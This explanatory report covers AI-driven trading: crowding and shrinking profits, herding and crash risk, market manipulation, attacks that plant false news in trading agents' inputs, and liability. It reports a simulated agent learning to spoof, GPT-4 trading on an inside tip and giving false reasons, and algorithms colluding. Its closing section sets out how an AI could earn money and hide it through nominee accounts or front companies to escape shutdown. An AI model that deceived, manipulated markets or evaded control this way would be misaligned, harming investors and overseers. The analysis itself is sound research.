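*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models a market in which every investor sees the same public record of past prices, company payouts and economic figures. Each investor also has a private clue, such as a supplier's remark about strong orders. A stronger AI finds more patterns in the same public record.

Suppose the record contains a subtle sign that a company will pay out more than expected. If only a few small investors have an AI that notices the sign, they can buy without moving the price much. If many have one, their buying raises the price until it reflects most of the good news. Investors with weaker AI can then infer from the higher price that others have found good news, though noise in the price keeps them from being sure, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

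When signals follow a bell curve and forecasts are correct, the value of upgrading to a stronger AI is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\, I(\text{payoff};\, M \mid p, s, \mathcal{F})$$

where $\gamma$ measures how cautious the investor is about risk, and $M$ is what the stronger AI can extract from the public record beyond $\mathcal{F}$, what the weaker one extracts. The investor also knows the price $p$ and the private clue $s$. $I$ measures how much $M$ reduces the remaining uncertainty about the payoff. It equals half the natural logarithm of the variance without $M$ divided by the variance with it.

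If the stronger AI reduces the variance from 1 to 0.95, for example, the upgrade is worth ½ ln(1/0.95), or about 0.026, to an investor with a $\gamma$ of 1. If rivals' trades have already put half of that improvement into the price, the investor starts from a variance of 0.975, and the same upgrade is worth only 0.013.

In Shimao's numerical example, the benefit of upgrading falls 56% as advanced AI spreads, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's monetary units. Shimao also trained neural networks to trade in a simulated market, where the benefit fell 44%, from 0.0213 to 0.0119. The upgrade kept some of its value in both cases, but the exact percentages depend on how Shimao set up the markets, and the neural-network figures average only three training runs.

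The model also predicts that prices will become worse at revealing new facts. When AI explains more of an asset's payoff, investors rely less on their private information, so less of it reaches the price. In one example, the precision with which prices reveal private news fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when advanced AI arrived, and to 2.07 after investors retrained their models on the new prices. An agent that reads only public pages is therefore competing to profit from the kind of information that AI trading puts into prices most thoroughly.

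Real data are consistent with this, though the effects are small. Shimao forecast 58,807 quarterly earnings results with a simple model and a richer one, then gave both models the share's current price, its latest monthly return and the company's market value. This reduced the squared error by 0.60% for the simple model and by 0.14% for the richer one, presumably because the richer model's forecasts already reflected more of the information in the price. The test did not measure trading profits.

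### Signs that profits are shrinking

Investors have long been able to copy strategies from academic journals. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 published patterns in share returns. Average returns were 26% lower than in the original data during the years between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 points of the 58% decline to luck in the original data, and the other 32 to investors who traded on the research.

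Profits from language-model news signals have also fallen. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, report these Sharpe ratios for their overnight-news strategy:

| Period | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call the fall in the Sharpe ratio from 6.54 to 1.22 suggestive evidence that wider use of language models made prices more accurate. But the largest drop came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, since OpenAI released it in November 2022. The later drops could be chance, because a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 when measured over one year and about 1.5 when measured over five months. The whole fall is harder to explain by chance, but that doesn't show that AI caused it.

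Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, estimated the best Sharpe ratio that traders could achieve with strategies built on one shared forecasting model. The estimate fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025. Crowding could explain the decline, but so could the model becoming outdated as markets changed.

AI also makes it easier for new traders to compete. *AIDA* (2026) combines a registry of 5,868 AI outages with trading records from Ethereum, a blockchain where anyone can see the prices and write a program to exploit differences between them. The number of active addresses doing this quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, although one person can run several addresses. During the outages, fewer new trading programs appeared, but existing ones kept trading. Attackers who trade just before and after other people's orders became less common over the same period. They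 need private access to orders, which AI coding tools can't provide.

### How much trading depends on ChatGPT

Outages can also be used to measure how much share traders rely on AI. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in American shares fell significantly when ChatGPT was down. The study covered eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the research was done, give different figures for the drop. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at about 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* at about 6%.

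According to Chong, trading did not fall until about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to research trades and not to place orders. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news and those owned by many institutions that trade often. Some investors may have waited for ChatGPT to come back, so the drop does not mean that ChatGPT chose 6% or 10% of trades. Cheng told Lee that large institutions now use several AI tools, so a single outage should matter less to them.

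Prices moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed traders were active. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run, as Shimao's model would predict for public information.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) concludes from 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that ChatGPT gives individual investors similar opinions, so their mistakes no longer cancel out. During the outages, individual investors made 6.3% fewer trades, and shares moved together less. The strongest common movement explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% at the same times on the previous five trading days. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall after individuals sold and then recover within a few days, which suggests overreaction.

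Some of He's estimates seem too large to be due to ChatGPT alone. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5% during outages that removed only about 6% of individual investors' trades. There were just 21 outages, so a few calm afternoons could account for part of the drop. The data also didn't include what investors asked ChatGPT or what it answered.

Both effects could be real. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI makes prices more accurate at first, then less accurate as more traders adopt it and their errors become correlated. The study also found that prices absorbed information more slowly during ChatGPT outages, so adoption in that period may still have been low enough for AI to be making prices more accurate.

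### Why AI traders make the same choices

Giving an AI different instructions may not make its choices independent. Steven Edwards used GPT-4o to simulate 100 investors, with philosophies ranging from bargain hunting to environmental investing, and asked each to choose 50 American shares. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) reports that 92% of the 50 shares they chose most often were also chosen using one plain prompt with no personality. A group of 25 simulated investors reproduced about 88% of the full group's result.

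Together, the simulated investors named 1,059 different shares, compared with the 50 they would have named if they had all chosen the same portfolio. But their unusual choices were spread across many companies, so the group's favorites were still the famous companies that the model would have chosen anyway. A thousand customers who give the model different instructions could likewise push up the prices of the same few shares.

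Weighted by company size, those favorites returned 29.5% a year from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. Their alpha was about 10% a year and statistically significant. Edwards attributes it mainly to large technology companies during the AI boom, which is also a problem for Chen and Pu's result.

Using models from different companies may not help much either. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading situations and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. What remained was more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues show why adding more traders cannot remove such shared errors. If each trader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average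 correlation between errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error of $N$ traders is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, but the second stays the same. For the seven models, the second term was 0.010, while a single model's variance was 0.021. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only by about half.

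When AI traders act on the same information, they can make prices more accurate if that information is right. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed a share's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight comments claiming that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than its stated value. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. An agent that had checked the claim and traded against the others could have profited if it could hold its position until the price recovered.

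Trading on a false pattern can also make it look real. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that when many models trade on the same false signal, their orders can move prices in the predicted direction for a while. Traders who join late then buy at inflated prices and lose money when the others sell.

Funds have lost money in ways that fit this pattern, even without language models. As an example of what happens when many funds hold similar positions, Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* cites an estimate that funds betting on some shares and against others lost 4% in less than two months in the summer of 2025, while the market gained 8%.

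### What could turn herding into a crash

Shared opinions are less closely linked to a market-wide crash than they seem. Kohli (2026) simulated AI agents that manage money for many clients in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli calculates that at this concentration, the clients' opinions would vary only as much as those of about two independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over many providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different models tend to agree.

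In the simulation, these shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic safety rules, which made many agents sell when volatility rose or losses reached a limit. Varying the rules between clients, spreading out orders and limiting how much agents could sell at once reduced the worst sell-offs by 63%. Spreading clients across more AI providers had almost no effect. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents in charge of 10% of the market, the crash was about 8.6 percentage points deeper. These results depend on Kohli's assumptions about how clients and agents behave.

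Regulators have become more specific about such risks. European and international bodies had already warned about AI-driven herding by 2024, and the Bank of England did so in 2025, according to He. In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find someone to trade with. Nikhil Rathi, head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that AI had magnified risks from volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

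Other regulators have warned mainly about high share prices, borrowing by individual investors and cyberattacks. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) covers these warnings, which came from the international Financial Stability Board and from American and Canadian regulators. The US futures regulator set up a task force in March 2026 that covers AI, among other topics. According to Sury, that regulator and the US securities regulator have indicated that firms' existing duties to supervise trading and keep records apply to AI. If Kohli's simulation is right, requiring firms to use different models would do little to prevent a crash, but a rule about automatic selling could help.

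### When an edge lasts longer

Shimao's result also implies that an AI is worth more when few traders use a similar one. An AI clearly ahead of all others would keep that extra value until rivals caught up.

*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) develops a theory of how such a lead ends. A pattern in the market stays profitable while finding it takes more computation than other traders have. As their computing power grows, they find it too, and publication speeds this up. The theory gives no estimate of how long this would take. The lead also has to be in forecasting, but the strongest models in *Investor's Last Exam* were far ahead in research and only slightly ahead in predicting outcomes.

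The owner of a superior AI could also keep it private. A company that sells access earns fees, but its customers' trades move prices to reflect the AI's conclusions. A private owner's trades also gradually reveal each piece of information, as in Kyle's model with continuous trading, but secrecy can protect the method, which may find something new the next day. Renaissance's Medallion fund has kept its methods secret for decades.

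Traders can have a private advantage even when they use a public model. Sheng and colleagues attribute part of hedge funds' gains from generative AI to AI specialists, and found no gains at other kinds of investment company. The CFA Institute suggests that as AI makes patterns easy to find, the advantage may shift to those who can tell which patterns are real.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

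Secrecy also makes public evidence about AI trading hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 teams each build a trading agent, and the ten teams whose agents have a real edge keep quiet and trade. Of the other 990, about 25 will get a significantly positive result by chance at the usual two-sided 5% threshold. If only those 25 publish, every published success will be false, even though ten good agents exist.

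Published successes therefore overstate what a typical agent can do, and flaws in backtests inflate the results further. Sury describes students whose strategy predicted Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly but failed when they tested it on dates after the model's training cutoff. If they had stopped at the first test, they would have had an impressive result to publish.

The owner of a profitable trading agent has little reason to enter a public contest, since other traders could study the agent's trades and copy them. The poor results in Alpha Arena and similar contests are therefore weak evidence about the best private systems, though they are good evidence about ordinary models with simple tools.

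This selection has less effect on records that traders cannot withhold, such as Taiwan's complete exchange data, the share holdings that American fund companies report each quarter, and XTX's company accounts. These records show that some people and machines have an edge, but none shows a language-model agent making large profits from public web pages. They also appear late or do not identify the technology behind a trade, so they could easily omit a private agent that began trading in 2026.

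## Profits from moving prices or using secret information

An AI agent that can post on the web as well as read it could make money without forecasting well. It could spread a false report and trade on the price move, place orders meant to mislead other traders, or trade on news that is not yet public. Most of this is illegal in countries with large stock markets. The law is less clear about trading algorithms that learn to compete less with each other without any agreement to do so.

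### False news

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press account on Twitter and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED reports that the main share indexes lost 1% within minutes, and cites a Reuters estimate that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* reports that the news agency and the White House denied the story within minutes, and that the index ended the day up 1.04%. In three of those minutes, traders exchanged more than 620,000 S&P 500 futures contracts.

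A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon had a smaller effect on 22 May 2023. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3%, and experts thought the image was made with AI, according to Associated Press' *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* (2023). The dip lasted ten minutes, according to Deccan Herald. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) says the image was possibly the first AI-generated one to move the market.

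A much larger price move in April 2025 required neither AI nor hacking. Posts on X exaggerated what a White House adviser had said in an interview and claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Fortune (2025) reported that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. Jones (2025) puts the value that appeared and vanished within minutes at $2.4 trillion. The source of the claim is still unclear. According to PolitiFact, prices began to rise at 10:09 a.m., two minutes before the first post on X.

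| False report | Move in the S&P 500 | Most that a $1 million bet without leverage could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| White House explosions, 2013 | −1% | $10,000 |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | −0.3% | $3,000 |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | +7% | $70,000 |

A trader would need a $100 million position to make $1 million from a 1% fall, and would have to open it just before the false report and close it within minutes. A regulator would find that pattern highly suspicious.

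An agent would also struggle to gain credibility. A hedge fund manager told Reuters in 2013 that the market would not have fallen if he had posted the same words himself, and a new account run by an agent would be trusted even less. By then, though, anonymous hoaxes had already moved the share prices of individual companies. Small companies are probably the easiest targets, but their low trading volumes limit the possible profit.

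### Deceptive orders

Spoofing means placing orders that you intend to cancel before they go through. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, and the spoofer sells to them. The practice can be profitable on a large scale. In 2020 the US futures regulator, the CFTC, reached a record $920 million settlement in a spoofing case.

An AI can discover spoofing without anyone suggesting it. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) placed a learning agent in a simulated market with about a thousand other traders and rewarded it only for profit after costs. The agent found that spoofing was its most profitable strategy. The spoofing hurt ten fast traders who predicted prices from the list of waiting orders. The slower traders did somewhat better than before, presumably because the fast ones could no longer exploit them as much.

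Byrd then trained a detector to recognize spoofing in sequences of 20 actions and used it to reduce the agent's rewards:

$$r' = r \times (1 - \Theta)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a profitable sale and $\Theta$ is the detector's score, from 0 for honest trading to 1 for certain spoofing. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than a spoofer would have made. Byrd's agent had only a handful of possible actions, and one of them canceled waiting orders and placed new ones nearby, so spoofing was easy for it to discover. An agent in a real market would have far more options, and its rivals would be harder to fool.

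### The Jane Street case

A trader can also move prices with orders it intends to carry out. If a firm holds options on a share index, trading enough of the shares in the index may raise the value of the options by more than the share trades cost. India's market regulator, SEBI, suspects the American trading firm Jane Street of influencing an index of bank shares to profit from options. In July 2025, SEBI barred the firm from the Indian market and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million, as unlawful gains. It lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the money, according to Joshi's *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs*.

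Jane Street denies manipulating prices (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It has described the trades as ordinary arbitrage, which means profiting from a gap between two prices that should match. It also argues that investigations by the regulator, SEBI, and by India's National Stock Exchange had cleared it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI answered in October 2026 that the firm was demanding an "absurd" amount of data to delay the investigation (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026).

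In the latest ruling, on 9 December 2026, India's Securities Appellate Tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over missing records of Jane Street's own orders and trades, along with anonymized details of the orders on the other side of those trades. It refused the firm's requests for third-party complaints, surveillance alerts and SEBI's internal deliberations. Business Today's *Jane Street gets partial relief* (2026) suggests that the ruling could set a precedent for how open regulators must be. The tribunal has not decided whether Jane Street manipulated anything, and SEBI's investigation continues.

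If SEBI is right, moving prices can be far more profitable than forecasting them. The sum SEBI impounded is about 80 times the yearly profit of $7.2 million estimated earlier for Chen and Pu's web-search strategy. But moving an index of large banks takes a great deal of capital, so only traders who are already rich can do it.

### Stolen and leaked announcements

A trader who sees a company's results before the public does needs little skill to profit. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers based in Ukraine broke into firms that distribute press releases and passed unpublished announcements to traders. In August 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 32 people and companies with making more than $100 million from the scheme, which it said it had uncovered with the help of software that searches trading records for suspicious patterns. In 2016 hackers entered the SEC's own filing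 system, EDGAR, and read documents that companies had submitted early as tests. The SEC said in 2019 that traders had made $4.1 million by using these documents before at least 157 earnings announcements. In 2023 the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin received a nine-year prison sentence for a similar scheme, which made about $90 million from reports stolen from companies that help others file with the SEC.

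The pattern of trades can reveal such a scheme. Suppose half of all companies use the same distributor, and a trader bets on 20 announcements that all went through it. The odds of this happening by chance are about one in a million. An AI that stole announcements would leave the same pattern unless it mixed in many other trades, which would cost money and add risk.

Occasionally a company publishes its results online early by mistake. In April 2015 the data firm Selerity found Twitter's quarterly results on the company's investor page shortly before the planned release, and the shares fell about 18% that day. An agent that checks thousands of pages could find such mistakes without hacking anything, but they are too rare to support a trading strategy.

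### GPT-4 and the inside tip

In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated company that needed better results. A simulated coworker gave it an inside tip, but its instructions warned that management would disapprove of trading on such information. GPT-4 usually made the trade anyway. When later asked about inside information, it gave a different reason for the trade more than 80% of the time, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

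*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that people read too much into the result. How often the model used the tip depended heavily on whether its instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged insider trading. The researchers had also written the pressure and temptation into the story the model was continuing, so its behavior does not prove that it intended to deceive. But a company that deploys a trading agent also supplies pressure and instructions, so the behavior matters whatever caused it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its percentages do not show how often a 2026 model would do the same.

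### Knowing about an AI release in advance

AI developers now have a kind of secret information that hardly existed a few years ago: advance knowledge of their own announcements, which can move other companies' share prices. In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. In February 2026, Thomson Reuters fell about 16% in a day after Anthropic released tools for legal work. Later that month, IBM fell about 13% after Anthropic described how its coding agent could modernize programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. Other news may have contributed to these falls.

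American law treats an employee of an AI company and the company itself differently. Insider trading generally means trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to someone. An employee with no connection to IBM who bet against it before such an announcement would probably still break the law, because the information belongs to the employer. In 2024 a US jury found a drug company employee liable on similar grounds. He had learned that his employer was about to be sold and bought options on a rival, whose shares then rose.

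The AI company itself breaches no such duty by using its own plans, unless it has promised confidentiality to a partner. In the United States, it might therefore be allowed to bet against a competitor before a release. European law is stricter because it restricts trading on inside information whether or not the trader owes anyone a duty. Nobody seems to have tested either set of rules on a product release by an AI developer. The question could arise in practice because DeepSeek's founder also runs a hedge fund, High-Flyer, though there is no public evidence that the fund traded on the 2025 release.

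Knowing about a release is also less valuable than knowing a company's earnings, because the market's response is harder to guess. The players in Haghani and White's experiment did barely better than chance, even though they had the next day's front page. Many AI releases barely move any share price, and a developer can't easily predict which ones will.

### Collusion without an agreement

Traders who have the same information would earn more if they all traded less. In Kyle's model of price impact, suppose two traders know that a share is worth $2 more than its price, and market makers raise the price by 9.4 cents for every 10,000 shares ordered. If the traders compete, each buys about 70,700 shares, the price rises by $1.33, and each makes about $47,000. If each instead buys 53,000 shares, the price rises by $1, and each makes $53,000.

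Each trader is tempted to cheat. If one buys 79,500 shares while the other holds back, the cheater makes about $60,000 and the one who holds back makes about $40,000. People usually solve this problem with a secret agreement and a threat to punish cheats. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simple learning algorithms can reach the higher profits without communicating.

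Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each trade, it updates one entry:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\pi + \rho\,Q_{\text{next}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just made, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the value of the best action in the situation that follows, $\rho$ is the weight on the future, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries one at random. In the simulations, several such algorithms had each asset's true value as an input and traded the asset alongside noise traders and a market maker. Other investors in the market ignored news, buying when the price was low and selling when it was high.

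Collusion arose in two ways:

- **Punishment.** The algorithms traded gently as long as prices moved moderately. After an unusually large move, which suggested that someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, and everybody's profits fell. This happened only when there was little noise trading and many investors who ignored news. With more noise, the algorithms could not tell a cheat from chance.
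- **A learning error.** In noisier markets, or where prices were more efficient, the algorithms gave up on aggressive trading because of bad luck. Suppose an aggressive order is worth 10 on average and a gentle one 9, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and no weight on the future. One unlucky trade that loses 20 reduces the estimate for aggressive orders to 7, so the algorithm switches to gentle orders and rarely learns that it was wrong. A lucky profit of 40 raises the estimate to 13, but the algorithm then keeps placing aggressive orders, and their ordinary results bring the estimate back to 10.

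Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others. The punishing algorithms profited mainly from the investors who ignored news, while the mistaken ones profited mainly from noise traders.

Some objections concern the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement if the researchers say there was none. Dou and colleagues concede that the learning error may not count as collusion under a stricter definition, but reply that it harms other traders just as much.

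The objections about realism are more serious. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues describe the work as a qualitative proof of concept. All the traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps collusion. A better algorithm could also break the collusion that depends on a learning error. Dou and colleagues argue that nobody would want to introduce one, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would disappear. That is doubtful, since the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up, and firms competing for speed on stock exchanges did keep buying faster equipment.

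Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and comparing the rival's behavior in the two versions. When Q-learners traded shares, the rival did not react, and cheating was profitable. The high profits came from the learning error. With little noise, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. Dou and colleagues expect punishment in a market with investors who ignore news, which the test market lacked. The same kind of algorithm did punish cheating when it set prices for products.

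Current language models showed little sign of collusion in the trading test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as much as a competitive trader would, and did not respond to cheating. Some smaller models traded as little as a cartel would in some markets, but only because they followed crude rules that didn't account for the number of other orders.

Other learning methods may collude more readily. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a newer kind of algorithm that sets product prices. It could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations it learned punishments strong enough to make cheating unprofitable. That many periods would take a little over two trading days if each lasted a second, but about 200 years if each lasted a trading day. Goldstein (2026) describes follow-up simulations in which algorithms that plan ahead drove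 prices up together and then sold together, causing a crash.

Collusion would do little for an agent that has no advantage over other traders. In the example, both traders already know the true value, and holding back raises their profits by only an eighth. With ten traders, holding back would roughly triple profits, but Dou and colleagues found that collusion is harder to sustain with more traders.

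### False pages aimed at AI traders

False news can also mislead an agent that reads the web. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) planted invented news in the material that a simple trading agent read about 15 American shares. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and old model. The false news changed its decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for text that tried to give the agent new instructions. Without any planted text, its decisions did not change in 150 repeats.

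Stronger models were not reliably safer. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time and GPT-5 45%. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labeled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the items looked like ordinary headlines. Real attackers do not label false items, so a test with labels can make a model look much safer than it is.

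The agent's setup mattered at least as much. On one set of false reports, an agent with aggressive settings changed its decision 70% of the time, compared with 28% for a cautious one. Having a final decision-maker weigh the views of several analysts cut the attack success rate to about 9%, but letting the agents debate each other did not help.

Other tests, with different attacks, found smaller effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey from November 2026, reports one in which 26.7% of false items changed a trade. In another, altered headlines on a single day reduced annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. The survey also describes a test in which a rival shifted the prices an AI set by changing how market data looked, without changing any numbers.

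False information that changes a trading decision may not cause a loss. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, one false item had almost no effect on the agent's money, because ordinary price movements mattered more than a single bad trade. Repeated false good news left the victims richer on average, by $1,309 on $10,000, because most of the shares happened to rise. But the victims also took on more risk than they had chosen.

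The attacker would have to profit from the price move that the victims cause. Each deceived agent placed an order of about $16,000, so 1,000 agents buying the same share would place orders totaling $16 million. Under the square-root law, these orders would move the price of a share with 2% volatility by about 0.4% if its daily volume were $365 million, and by about 0.1% if it were $5 billion. Moves this small are hard to profit from after costs. If millions of people used similar agents, the effect could be much larger, because the agents would all react to the same page.

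Wang and Saxena's agent had no tools, so it could not search for a second source before trading. An agent with open web access could search for one and might reject many of the false reports. But checking takes time, and a trader who waits for confirmation often misses the price move when the news is true.

### Detection and liability

Regulators look for market abuse mainly in records of orders and trades. This works best when the abuse leaves a distinctive pattern, such as repeated purchases just before announcements or large orders that the trader always cancels. Collusion is harder to detect when an algorithm colludes by trading less than it would in a competitive market, because none of its orders look suspicious and outsiders do not know how much it would otherwise have traded.

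It is also hard to prove what an AI knew when it traded. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, studies of AI traders generally control what information is available on each date but don't record what information each decision used or where that information came from. Only one of the systems it reviewed logged how evidence led to a trade. Without such a log, a firm accused of insider trading could not show that its agent had relied on public pages, and a regulator would have difficulty proving otherwise.

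The agent's own explanations are weak evidence of why it acted. GPT-4 gave false reasons for its trade in the 2023 experiment, and most of the pricing agents in Tran and Yu's study that wrote about starting price wars never started one. Testing how a copy of the agent behaves is more reliable. Investigators cannot do this with a human trader, but they could with an AI if its owner kept the exact version that made the trades.

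An AI cannot be fined or imprisoned, so responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it. Much of the law depends on what they intended. Anyone who tells an agent to spread false news is plainly liable. Liability is less clear if an owner asks only for profit and the agent discovers manipulation on its own. *SoK* (2026), a review of security risks from AI agents in commerce, suggests this can happen. American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it, and under CFTC guidance reckless trading is not enough. Byrd concludes that accidental spoofing by an AI might therefore not be a violation. Competition law has a similar gap because it depends on communication or shared intent, and Dou and colleagues' algorithms had neither.

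The gap is narrowed by American rules against securities fraud, which can cover recklessness as well as intent, and by European law, which prohibits orders that give false signals about a share even if nobody meant to mislead. An owner who learns that an agent has been spoofing and leaves it running can no longer call the behavior accidental. Byrd's detector also weakens the excuse that nobody could have prevented the manipulation, at least for kinds that a firm can recognize in its own records.

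## Whether trading profits could buy influence

Writers on AI risk have long suggested that a capable AI could make money on the financial markets and use it to gain power. Their argument, put together from several sources, has five steps:

1. An AI agent gets a trading account and some starting money.
2. It forecasts prices better than other traders, so it earns more than the market.
3. It reinvests its profits until they are very large.
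4. It keeps control of the money, so that no developer, bank or court can take it away.
5. It spends the money on something that brings power, such as computers, companies, election campaigns or human helpers.

An early version of this idea appears in *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay that uses Jim Simons of Renaissance Technologies to show how much money computers can make from shares. Simons earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, explains economic productivity as making money "to spend on taking over the world". Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it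 substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do combined, so an AI that beat the market by a few percent a year would fall far short.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the strongest form of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He assumes only that an AI can do whatever a person working remotely can do, so it needn't be smarter than people. He estimates that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. Many copies would have the skills of highly paid people, including quantitative traders, and Karnofsky writes that "it seems quite possible for them to amass huge amounts of resources quickly". The AIs could teach human allies to make money, and the allies could rent servers and buy property where the AIs would be safe from shutdown.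 The authorities might not notice, because people would own everything on paper. Karnofsky considers only whether AIs could defeat humanity if they worked together against it, not whether they would try.

Having a huge number of copies of one model helps less in trading than in most other work, because the copies tend to pick the same shares. More generally, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether the economy could find useful work for hundreds of millions of new AI workers within about a year, though it still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible.

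The steps about earning and compounding are doubtful, because no public test has shown a language-model agent with a lasting edge in trading shares, and price impact would turn rapid growth into a roughly constant income. An AI that overcame both problems would still have to keep the money.

### Who controls the account

American brokers must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and tax number before opening an account, and then verify the customer's identity. If the customer is a company, they generally also ask who owns 25% or more of it and who runs it. An AI can't honestly pass these checks, because no major legal system treats it as a person that can own shares, sign contracts or sue. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that explicitly deny AI legal personhood. When an AI agent trades at Robinhood, the profits belong to the customer, who can switch the agent off.

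An AI acting for itself would therefore need an account in someone else's name. The simplest arrangement is for a person to open an account and let the AI trade in it. But that person would legally own the money and could keep it, and the AI couldn't sue to get it back. A promise of future profits might keep the person loyal while the profits lasted. Karnofsky also mentions threats and blackmail. An AI might instead open accounts with stolen identities and faked videos of the victims, but a broker that discovers the fraud can freeze the account.

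A company would be a sturdier front, since it can own shares and its managers can follow an AI's decisions. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might even let a program control a company with no human members. Someone would found a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must do whatever the program decides, and then leave. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that stays without members for a few months. Since March 2025, American companies have no longer had to report their owners to the Treasury, which makes a front company easier to hide, although its bank and broker will still ask who controls it.

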